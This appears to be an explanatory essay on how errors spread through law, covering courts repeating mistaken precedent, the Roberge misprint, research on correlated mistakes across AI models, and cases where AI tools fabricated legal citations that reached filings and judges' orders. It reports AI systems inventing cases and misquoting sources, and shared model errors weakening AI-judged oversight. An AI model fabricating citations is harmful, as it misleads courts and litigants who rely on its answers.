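Federal judges have disagreed about whether lower courts must accept the Supreme Court's factual claims. In a case about Wisconsin's voter identification law, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that lower courts "must accept findings by the Supreme Court" on legislative facts. The finding in that case was that identification rules increase public confidence in elections. Judge Richard Posner asked whether it helped the Supreme Court for lower courts to keep relying on a factual claim that later research had shown to be wrong.

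Easterbrook's position is strongest for premise facts. The Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending in *Citizens United* (2010) partly because it believed that such spending does not cause corruption. Montana's highest court then upheld a similar state law, citing evidence that corporate spending had corrupted the state's politics, and the Supreme Court reversed the decision. If every trial court could reopen the factual basis of a constitutional rule, the rule would vary from place to place. Larsen would therefore make an exception when the Supreme Court clearly states that a fact is part of the rule. The Jotwell review suggests that she doesn't need this exception, because Montana's court had to follow the rule whether or not its premise was true.

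The practice has probably grown since 2022, when the Supreme Court decided in *Bruen* that gun laws must fit the country's historical tradition. This test requires busy judges to do historical analysis. The Supreme Court hears about 70 cases a year, while an average federal trial judge handles more than 500. In January 2026 Larsen found 968 decisions by other courts that cited the historical pages of *Bruen*, though she did not count how many simply accepted the history as true.

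One Florida judge was unusually frank about why he relied on a dissent that Amy Coney Barrett had written as an appeals judge. He did so partly because "other judges have since extensively relied on her work". This reasoning produces a cascade, because each judge who relies on a source gives later judges another reason to rely on it.

A dissent can also introduce an error that later judges repeat. In a 2021 dissent, a federal appeals judge in California argued that guns holding more than ten rounds have a long history in America, and he described an early air rifle with a 22-shot magazine as state of the art. The political scientist Robert Spitzer later showed that the rifle had proved impractical and never caught on. In 2024, a dissenting judge in Washington, D.C., still cited the California dissent as his only authority for the long history of magazines holding more than ten rounds. Other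 courts have been more careful, including a federal court in Oregon that heard Spitzer as an expert witness and relied on his account.

### One wrong letter

In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle zoning rule that let neighbors block a new home for the elderly. The Court wrote that an owner's right to put land to any legitimate use "is properly within the protection of the Constitution". The first printed version mistakenly had "property" instead of "properly".

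That one letter changed the meaning. In the correct sentence, the Constitution limits how far the government may restrict the use of land. The misprint turns the use itself into something the landowner already owns, even if he still needs a permit for it. An owner refused a permit could then claim that the government had deprived him of property, and perhaps that it owed him compensation.

The Court had fixed the mistake by 1929, but according to a New York Times report reprinted by History News Network, it did not draw attention to the change. Two commercial publishers had already printed the wrong version. *A Reign of Error* (Wolf, 2021) found the wrong version still on Westlaw, one of the main databases lawyers use, and on the free sites of Cornell University and Justia. LexisNexis, Westlaw's main competitor, had the right word in the opinion but the wrong one in its headnote.

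Wolf lists fourteen reported cases from 1929 to 2020 whose opinions repeated the misprint, and fourteen opinions that quoted the sentence correctly. Nine of the cases with the error misquoted *Roberge* directly. The other five took the wording from one of two earlier decisions that had misquoted it. Eight of the cases with the error came from state and federal courts in Florida, where the state's highest court had adopted the wrong wording in 1930 as its own statement of the law. Later Florida courts could cite that decision without looking at *Roberge*.

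Careful people made the mistake too. In 2019 a federal appeals judge misquoted the sentence while rejecting a developer's argument based on it, although the developer's latest brief had quoted it correctly. That opinion is not among Wolf's fourteen. A 1995 law review article treated an accurate quotation as a typing error and "corrected" it to "property".

The misprint was probably harmless most of the time. Several courts that quoted it decided their cases on other grounds. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, it is hard to know whether the misprint changed any outcome, although it affected the arguments. In the most expensive example, a Florida trial judge awarded a developer more than $16 million in 2016 because a county had refused to change its land-use plan. The judge relied on a 1995 federal decision that had misquoted *Roberge*. An appeals court reversed the award in 2017.

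### How well courts contain bad precedent

Defenders of precedent reasonably reply that a judge who has to follow a bad decision does not have to extend it. She can distinguish it by pointing to a difference between the cases that makes the old rule inapplicable, or dismiss the troublesome statement as non-binding dicta. The losing side can also appeal. A rule that does real damage will keep leading to lawsuits until a judge narrows or overrules it, a process that some economic models of precedent formalize. Until then, even a mistaken rule helps people predict how courts will decide.

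For *Santa Clara*, the argument from stability is strong. Businesses and legislatures have relied on corporate personhood for well over a century, and undoing it would cause far more disruption than the headnote did. Justice Antonin Scalia, a critic of many past rulings, conceded that some cases are "so woven in the fabric of law" that courts should leave them alone, according to National Affairs' *Overrule Stare Decisis*. Courts have also limited the rule by distinguishing other cases from it, as in 1906, when the Supreme Court refused to let corporations invoke the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. But the argument from stability protects the rule whether or not it was correct, and that argument grew stronger during the years when nobody was asking for the reasons behind the rule.

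Stability is a much weaker reason to keep the recidivism claim. Legislatures may reasonably rely on the holding that a registry like Alaska's is not punishment, but nobody needs a false statistic to stay in place. Courts have had some success in limiting the claim by distinguishing the cases before them. In *Does v. Snyder* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Michigan's much harsher registry law did amount to punishment, and it noted that recent studies had cast significant doubt on *Smith*'s claims about recidivism. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that the state could not presume that every juvenile offender was dangerous. But the court repeated the error in the same opinion when it contrasted juveniles with adult offenders, who it said "have a high likelihood of reoffense".

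Exposing the statistic might not have changed *Smith* either. The Court asked only whether Alaska "could conclude" that offenders posed a substantial risk, and a state can meet that test with evidence much weaker than an 80% rate. It is therefore hard to say how many later cases would have been decided differently.

An appeal can miss an error that neither side disputes, as happened in the Florida developer's case. The county won because it had a rational basis for refusing the change. It had not disputed the trial judge's finding that the developer had a constitutionally protected interest, so the appeals court left that finding alone. Distinguishing an earlier case can also leave an error in place. In 1998, a federal judge declined to follow the 1995 decision and explained why it had misunderstood *Roberge*, but he repeated the misprint himself.

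Appeals correct wrong judgments, so a false statement can survive in a case that was decided correctly. A lawyer who can win on a simple ground has little reason to attack every doubtful sentence in the other side's authorities. With $16 million at stake, the county had good reason to look up the quotation, but if its lawyers had checked *Roberge* on Westlaw, they would have found the same wrong word that the developer and the judge were using.

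## When different AI models make the same mistake

A lawyer who checked the wording of *Roberge* on three websites could have found the same misprint on all of them. Three AI models can mislead a user in the same way if their errors are correlated, even when competing companies built them. Since 2025, several research groups have measured this correlation.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Counting how often two models agree is a poor test of whether they share errors, because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree on at least 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9). Researchers therefore either look only at the mistakes or subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

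The simplest measure of shared error is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

Other researchers calculate the correlation between two models' errors. It is 0 if one model's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 if both fail on exactly the same questions. This measure ignores which wrong answer each model gave, so the correlation can be 1 even when the models' wrong answers differ. In that case, anyone who asked both models would see them disagree and know that at least one was wrong.

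Goel's team devised a measure, called CAPA, that adjusts for accuracy and also treats different wrong answers as disagreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, and they would choose the same wrong answer on a third of that 1%, so the expected agreement is about 81.3%. If they agree on 92%, the score is (0.92 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.57. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of just its top choice.

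### Two large surveys

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong answers in two public collections of test results. The larger, from the AI company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced about 13%, because most of the questions had ten options. The other collection, from Stanford, covered 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. Its average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Every pair of models in the larger collection matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs in the smaller one.

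Some matches have an obvious explanation. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, and one was a version of the other that could also process images. But a Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim's team knew of no public connection between them.

Models from the same company matched more often, as did models with the same architecture. In the larger collection, these factors added about seven and eight percentage points. Even after accounting for them, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. This is a problem for anyone who wants a reliable second opinion, because the most accurate models are also the most likely to repeat each other's mistakes, even when they come from different companies.

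Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Shared mistakes also distort grading. Developers often use one model to judge another's answers, since human graders are slow and expensive. When Kim's team used a strong model's answers as the answer key, weaker models were overrated, because their wrong answers were marked correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Models better than the judge were underrated. In a test by Goel's team, a large Qwen model from Alibaba judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test with a proper answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A law firm that has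 one model check a brief drafted with another could run into the same problem.

These surveys tested models that are now old. Those that Kim and colleagues name include Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, and the Google model dates from 2023. Lawyers and researchers now mostly use much more accurate systems, so the averages of 42% and 60% may not apply to them. If the averages still rise with accuracy, they would be higher for current systems.

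### Tests of newer models

They do seem to be higher for legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models without web access, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 305 four-option questions written by law students and lawyers and reviewed by experts. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This may not be directly comparable with the figures from Kim's team, which are averages over pairs of models, but it is far above a third.

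Manrique's team also let the models vote. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored about 75%, so the team's conclusion that majority voting does not help is a little too strong. Someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained from voting. But if 15 models of that average accuracy had made errors independently on equally hard questions, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

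A few of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models never received, and one had a misprint in an answer option. These unfair questions probably explain little of the 87%, since only 27 of the 305 questions were answered incorrectly by twelve or more models.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides much thinner evidence. Ding compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and the smallest Claude model missed 15 of the same questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%). GPT-4.1 matched the middle model on 10 of 14 shared misses (71%) and the largest on 6 of 12 (50%). Models favor some option letters over others, so Ding calculated how often each pair would match from this habit alone and got 31%, 38% and 27%. The result for the largest model could still be chance, and Ding calls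 the comparison exploratory.

Ding's much larger main study looked instead at whether one model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer in at least 80% of 50 attempts. Those consistent answers were wrong 48% of the time, so getting the same answer again should not reassure anyone that it is correct.

It would help to know in advance which models are likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this for 38 models from their ordinary writing. They collected about 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then compressed pairs of responses. Texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the compressed size indicates how alike they are. Tieman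 and Markou corrected for how often each character appeared, which left mainly similarities in the order of the text. They then examined the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

Pairs of models that wrote most differently had about 48% less overlap in their failures, beyond what chance would produce, than pairs that wrote most alike, but they still failed together more often than chance predicts. A standard measure of whether two models' responses had similar meanings barely predicted shared failures, so a user can't conclude that two models will err independently because their answers seem to differ in meaning. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether a group of models chosen for their different writing gives better answers.

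### What several opinions are worth

A simple formula converts a correlation into a number of independent opinions. If *n* models err independently, averaging their errors divides the variance (a measure of random spread) by *n*. If every pair of models has an error correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because each model partly repeats the errors of the others. The group is therefore worth

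*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent models. Five models with *r* = 0 count as five. With *r* = 0.5 they count as 5/3, or 1.67, and with *r* = 1 they count as one. The result can never exceed 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand models are worth less than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently.

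People make correlated errors too. Kohli estimated that a group of ten human labelers was equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labelers, depending on the set of questions. The comparison favors people somewhat, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the one most people gave, and some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent models.

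The newest systems in any of these studies are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had them judge which of two responses to a prompt was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Because there were only two options, any two models that were both wrong had made the same choice.

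Hossain and colleagues increased a group's independence by adding weaker models. Six leading models were worth 1.88 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.83. Yet the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by themselves. The formula measures how much independent evidence a group provides, but Hossain's team warns that it doesn't predict how accurate the group's vote will be.

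### One mistake in many institutions

Most institutions will not consult a group of models. Each will use one, and the correlation then affects how mistakes are distributed across all of them. Suppose that 100 institutions answer the same question and each has a probability of 0.1 of getting it wrong. On average 10 will be wrong, whatever the correlation. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from that average, is

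√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 + 99*r*))

With *r* = 0, the standard deviation is 3, so the number of institutions that are wrong will usually be between about 4 and 16. The standard deviation rises to about 21 with *r* = 0.5.

A standard deviation larger than the average means that most questions cause few errors and a few cause many. For example, the correlation is exactly 0.5 if every institution relies on the same source, which is wrong one time in ten, for a random half of the questions, and each finds its own answer for the other half. All 100 institutions will then be wrong together on one question in twenty. This would essentially never happen if they always worked independently.

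An institution can't detect this risk from its own records, because its error rate is 10% whether or not other institutions make the same errors. Someone has to compare institutions to see it. This is a problem for courts, which look to each other for confirmation but can't easily tell whether other courts reached a rule independently.

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analyzed a similar problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). An algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that firms choosing job applicants can end up worse off as a group if they all use the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than each firm's own judgment.

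Kim and colleagues simulated such a job market with real resumes. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants at random and independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% received none. So using a variety of models did not prevent firms from rejecting the same people. Some of this overlap is reasonable, because some applicants were unsuited to the job. Two members of Kim's team, Peng and Garg, also argued in earlier work that monoculture can even benefit applicants on average, since those who receive several offers can choose the job they prefer.

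Nobody has measured *r* for real courts or journals. It could be higher than the correlation between models, since many institutions use the same model. It could also be much lower, because their staff ask different questions and correct some of the answers.

### Why models err alike

Models from different companies learn largely from the same public text. If most web pages about tenants' deposits state a time limit that the legislature has since changed, any model trained on them is likely to state the old limit. One of the Colombian questions depended on a 2024 ruling by the country's Constitutional Court, and only one of the 15 models answered it correctly. Manrique and colleagues think the ruling was probably too recent to be in the models' training data. A gap like that affects every model trained at about the same time.

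Models can also share mistakes through common ancestry, because developers often build a new model by further training an older one, and mistakes can survive the process. *HalluScore* (2026) tested how often models state falsehoods. For pairs of models from the same family, the questions that drew false statements overlapped by 66–70%, though these figures don't measure whether the false answers matched. Ancestry seems to matter less among strong models. Kohli found that models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones. In the Colombian study, Claude Opus answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet.

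Developers also train models on the answers of other companies' models, which could pass mistakes from one company to another. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep training on other models' answers from distorting their results, but this does not rule out copying between companies. None of the studies here isolates the effect of such copying.

A model that searches the web can also pick up an error from its search results. If two chatbots use the same search index, a highly ranked page can give both the same error, or correct one that both would otherwise have made. The models in the Colombian benchmark answered from memory, so it did not capture either effect. The role of shared search indexes is therefore an inference from how such systems work.

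Tests have found little support for some other possible causes. Goel's team found that question difficulty explained little of the trend toward similar mistakes, and that an unusual model architecture did not seem to make models differ much. The trend was stronger in models that developers had further trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain's team tested one form of this further training on three small models, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

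Wrong answer keys could also account for part of the correlation. If the key to a question is wrong, every model that answers correctly will appear to make the same mistake. This affects strong models most. Suppose 3 keys in 100 are wrong. They could account for at most 3 of the 50 apparent errors made by a model that scores 50%, but 3 of the 10 made by a model that scores 90%. Ding suspects that a few of his science questions have wrong keys, including one on which all four models rejected the official answer and chose the same alternative. Hossain and colleagues deliberately changed up to 10% of the answers in their key, and the correlation barely changed. But they used small models that were right only 63% of the time, so the test is weaker evidence about the strongest models.

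### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement between models can help distinguish real citations from fabricated ones. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models from seven developers for references in four academic fields and looked up the resulting 69,557 citations in three databases. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of citations did not match a real work. Of the titles that only one model named, 16.5% matched, compared with 87.4% of those that two models named and 95.6% of those that three or more named. Elsewhere in the paper, Naser gives 91.8% for three models. Asking one model repeatedly also helped. Of the titles that appeared in only one of three attempts, 28.6% matched, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

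The contrast is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Naser estimates that 58% of the unmatched citations were real works with slightly wrong details. When a model garbles a real title in its own way, no other model names the resulting title and no database contains it, so it counts as a failed match in the single-model group. Naser tested mostly small and mid-sized models, and none of them could search for sources. Even so, invented references in his data were mostly specific to one model.

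Two models that each invent a paper title will rarely produce the same one, because there are so many possible titles. A real paper's title, however, can appear in the training data of several models. When three models name the same title, it was most likely in the training data of all three.

Agreement between models is poor evidence that something exists when an invented name is easy to predict. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined nonexistent code packages that models recommended to Rust programmers. More than one model invented the same package in 55% of cases for one class of these errors and 25% for the other. Agreement also means less once a fabricated reference is in circulation. For example, a nonexistent article attributed to a scholar named Williamson keeps reappearing in reference lists.

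Errors in a claim usually vary much less. A time limit for suing is likely to be one, two, three or perhaps six years, and an outdated statute or a popular misunderstanding can lead every model to the same wrong number. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If they err independently on four-option questions, an answer they agree on is wrong about 0.4% of the time. If instead their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, an answer they agree on is wrong 3.7% of the time. That is still better than the 10% error rate of one model alone, but about nine times the rate for independent models.

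Those figures are averages over many questions. When most of the training text is wrong about a point, agreement between models is almost no evidence that they are right, and a user usually can't tell which points those are.

Agreement among models that a source exists also doesn't show that they describe it correctly. Naser found that the real works his models cited tended to be famous ones, and a work can be famous partly because people misquote it. Several models asked about opioids and addiction might all name Porter and Jick's 1980 letter, having learned about it from the hundreds of articles that misrepresent it.

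## Fabricated citations in court filings and judgments

Most of the AI mistakes that courts have documented are fabricated citations, and most of those went no further than the filing that introduced them. A few have reached a judge's order, and at least one remained in the corrected version of an order.

### Caught in the filing

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because the treaty on international flights sets a two-year limit for suing. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. He had only practiced in state courts and did not know federal bankruptcy law, so he asked ChatGPT, which gave him cases that supported the argument.

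Judge P. Kevin Castel set out what happened next in *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel, 2023). Another lawyer at the firm, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing on March 1, 2023, after reading it only for style and grammar. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven. Castel couldn't find them either, and in April he ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They handed in excerpts, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of such decisions. The lawyers did not begin to admit the truth until May 25. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

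Schwartz had looked for the main case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it, though it is unclear whether he looked before the first filing or only before the second. He remembered thinking "Maybe it's unpublished" and "Maybe it was appealed."

ChatGPT's text of *Varghese* cited several more decisions that did not exist, and a quick search for some of them might have reassured him. One of them, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, shares its name with a real Supreme Court decision on a different subject, so a search by name alone would have found a case. The volume and page number given for it led to another real case, about a Native American tribe.

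Fake cases can also spread by accident after they are known to be fake. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm listed three of the fake cases in their brief's table of authorities. They caught and corrected the mistake themselves, and Castel mentioned it in a footnote as a sign of the potential for mischief.

### Adopted by a trial court

In a Georgia divorce case, a trial court cited two fabricated cases in an order. The husband filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, only by publishing a notice. The court granted the divorce in July. In October 2023, Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not made a reasonable effort to find her. His lawyer's response cited seven cases that do not appear to exist, and the court cited two of them when it denied her request.

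The husband's lawyer appears to have written that order herself. Judges often ask one side to draft an order for them to sign, so a court's order can be written entirely by an advocate. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals made no finding about who or what had inserted the cases. In July 2026 a judge in Fulton County, Georgia, extended her rules on certifying citations to cover proposed orders as well as briefs (Emadi, *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

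On appeal, Shahid pointed out that the two cases did not exist. The husband's lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief with 15 citations, seven to fictitious cases and four to real cases about something else. One of the fictitious cases supported a request that Shahid pay the legal fees for the appeal. The request was also wrong in law, because Georgia's courts had held for more than thirty years that the statute in question does not allow this.

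The appeals court threw out the order, required a new hearing and imposed a $2,500 penalty on the lawyer, the most it could. But Shahid had needed the court's permission to appeal, and she had no transcript of the hearing. Without a transcript, an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Shahid overcame that presumption because both cited cases plainly did not exist. It would probably have been harder to overcome if the cases had been real but cited for the wrong rule.

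### Written by the court itself

In New Jersey, the errors began in the judge's office. Shareholders had sued the drug company CorMedix, claiming that it had misled them about a product, and on June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the suit. Three weeks later, CorMedix's lawyer wrote to him with a list of mistakes in his opinion. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* gives the list. The opinion misstated the outcomes of three earlier suits, citing them in support of letting this one go ahead when judges had dismissed all three. It also contained quotations that do not appear in the decisions he cited, and two remarks attributed to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making.

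All the cases cited in Neals's opinion seem to have been real, according to Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes*, so its errors were misrepresented sources rather than fabricated citations.

Shareholders suing a different drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, had already submitted the opinion to their own court as additional authority. The opposing lawyers found some of the errors, and the shareholders' lawyers said they would withdraw the submission. By July 22, lawyers in the Outlook case were discussing the errors in their briefs, according to the letter from CorMedix's lawyer that The Volokh Conspiracy published. Neals withdrew the opinion on July 23.

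In October, Neals (2025) explained that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his rules, and that his chambers had released an early draft by mistake before anyone reviewed it. In his corrected opinion in August, he again refused to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Perhaps the errors had never affected the result. A judge may also be unlikely to change his decision on a question two months after first deciding it.

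Judge Henry Wingate's errors lasted much longer. In June 2025 a group of teachers, students, parents and organizations challenged a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and colleges. On July 20 Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law briefly until the court can hear more. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, lists what the appeals court later found wrong with it:

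- It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, and two defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles.
- It stated, with no evidence, that the law had already led three colleges and universities to cancel DEI programs.
- It quoted four phrases from the law that are not in the law.
- It cited sworn statements by four people who do not appear in the record and "may not even exist".

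The state's lawyers asked for clarification on July 22. The next day Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, dated July 20, and removed the original from public view. But the corrected version cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. By the end of the month, the news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation, and The Volokh Conspiracy had repeated that no such case seemed to exist.

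The state then asked Wingate to put the original order back on the record, marked as superseded. He refused on August 1, calling the errors clerical. He also declined to explain them further and noted that neither side had asked him to lift or change the order, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. He later issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a lawsuit continues.

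In October, Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges to ask what part AI had played. His letter to Wingate complained of "serious inaccuracies" (Grassley, 2025). Wingate (2025) answered that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that his chambers had posted an early draft that skipped the usual review. He wrote that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in legal reasoning. His answer explains how the first order went out, but it does not mention *Cousins*, which was still in the version his chambers had supposedly fixed.

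Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that when the case reached the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, one judge asked how the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the ruling. On October 22, 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the panel threw out the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. The majority found "extraordinarily grave errors", including the *Cousins* citation and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. The third judge joined only the final paragraph, which stated the result.

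The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Mississippi can enforce it again while the case continues (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). So the errors harmed the plaintiffs, who had not made them. The panel imposed no sanction on Wingate. Eight months earlier, the Fifth Circuit had ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for failing to check a brief she had drafted with AI, and for not being forthcoming about it.

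Anyone with access to a legal database could have found in a few minutes that *Cousins* was not a real case. Journalists questioned it within days, but another fifteen months passed before a court said that it did not exist.

### Cases outside the United States

Courts elsewhere encountered fabricated citations just as early. In May 2023, a month before Castel's decision, an appeals court in Western Australia dismissed the appeal of a man who had represented himself, perhaps with help from ChatGPT. The court called the authorities he relied on fictitious. Charlotin also lists a case in Manchester from the same month.

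Experienced advocates in England have since made the same mistake. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI tool had invented and attributed to a senior judge. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes the case, drawing on a Guardian report. A senior Crown prosecutor also cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to an extract in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Chatbots were the usual source of invented cases when AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) appeared in June, but the prosecutor's error suggests that lawyers can also pick them up from an internet search.

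In each of these cases, the judges noticed that the authority was invented. Judges elsewhere have responded in different ways. In Israel, a court in Tel Aviv dismissed the claim of a party whose lawyer had cited one fabricated case, while a court in Nazareth ruled for the side that had cited a fabricated case but refused to award it legal costs.

### What the database counts

Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database that tries to list every decision in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on false material generated by AI. He generally leaves out cases where the only evidence is an opponent's accusation, with some exceptions that he describes as a judgment call. A version whose latest decision dates from January 23, 2026 had 912 cases. By May 17 there were 1,455, an increase of almost five a day. The total reportedly reached 2,184 by October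 10, about the same pace.

The 50 most recent decisions in the January version cover about two weeks. American courts issued 44 of them, Israeli courts three, and courts or tribunals in Chile, Britain and Australia one each. The person who used AI was a self-represented litigant in 28 of the decisions, a lawyer in 21 and a prosecutor in one. Nobody knows how many filings each group drafts with AI, so these counts do not show that self-represented litigants are more careless with it.

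A mistake appears in the database only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision. The total could therefore rise because more people are using AI, because judges are checking more carefully or because more readers are sending him cases. A court can also leave an error unidentified. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, one of the January entries, the court did not establish whether the plaintiff's brief contained invented material. Charlotin's own automated checker flagged at least two invented items and several misrepresentations in the brief.

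The database may also include human mistakes wrongly attributed to AI. Only three of the 50 entries name an AI tool, and 44 list AI use only as "implied", often because a nonexistent case looks like a chatbot's work.

Other counts use different criteria. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in late October by including suspected ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. The Bureau's figure also covers AI-written witness statements, including one that a police officer produced with Microsoft's Copilot.

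All these counts capture some kinds of error better than others. Of the 50 January entries, 47 involved at least one fabricated case, 16 involved a misrepresented real case, and only two involved reliance on a decision that a later court had overturned. Fabricated cases are the easiest of these errors to catch, so the true proportions are probably less lopsided, though AI models may still fabricate cases far more often than they make the other mistakes.

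### Tools built for lawyers

Companies that sell legal research tools offer AI systems that search real decisions before answering, which ought to prevent fabricated citations. In the best-known test, now dated, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, in 2024. The tools in their study, *Hallucination-Free?*, gave a false answer, or cited a source that did not support the answer, between 17% and 33% of the time. Earlier Stanford research had found much higher error rates in general-purpose models. According to a law review article that Watkins quotes, ChatGPT 3.5 and two of its contemporaries gave false answers at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling.

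The models and products have changed a great deal since then, so these rates are weak evidence of what a lawyer would get today. The 2026 Colombian benchmark is much more recent, but it tested general-purpose models working from memory, not the products that law firms buy.

Magesh's team counted an answer as an error if it cited a real case for something the case did not support. Retrieval does not rule this out, because a tool can find a real decision about tenants' deposits and still misstate what it decided. If lawyers switch from chatbots to retrieval tools, judges will probably see fewer fabricated citations, but misrepresented sources may decline much less. The total in Charlotin's database could then fall faster than the number of errors in filings.

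Even a professional legal research service can supply a citation to a case that doesn't exist. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a federal case in California, a declaration cited a nonexistent criminal case from Wisconsin. The court accepted that the error came from relying on Bloomberg Law and declined to impose sanctions because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

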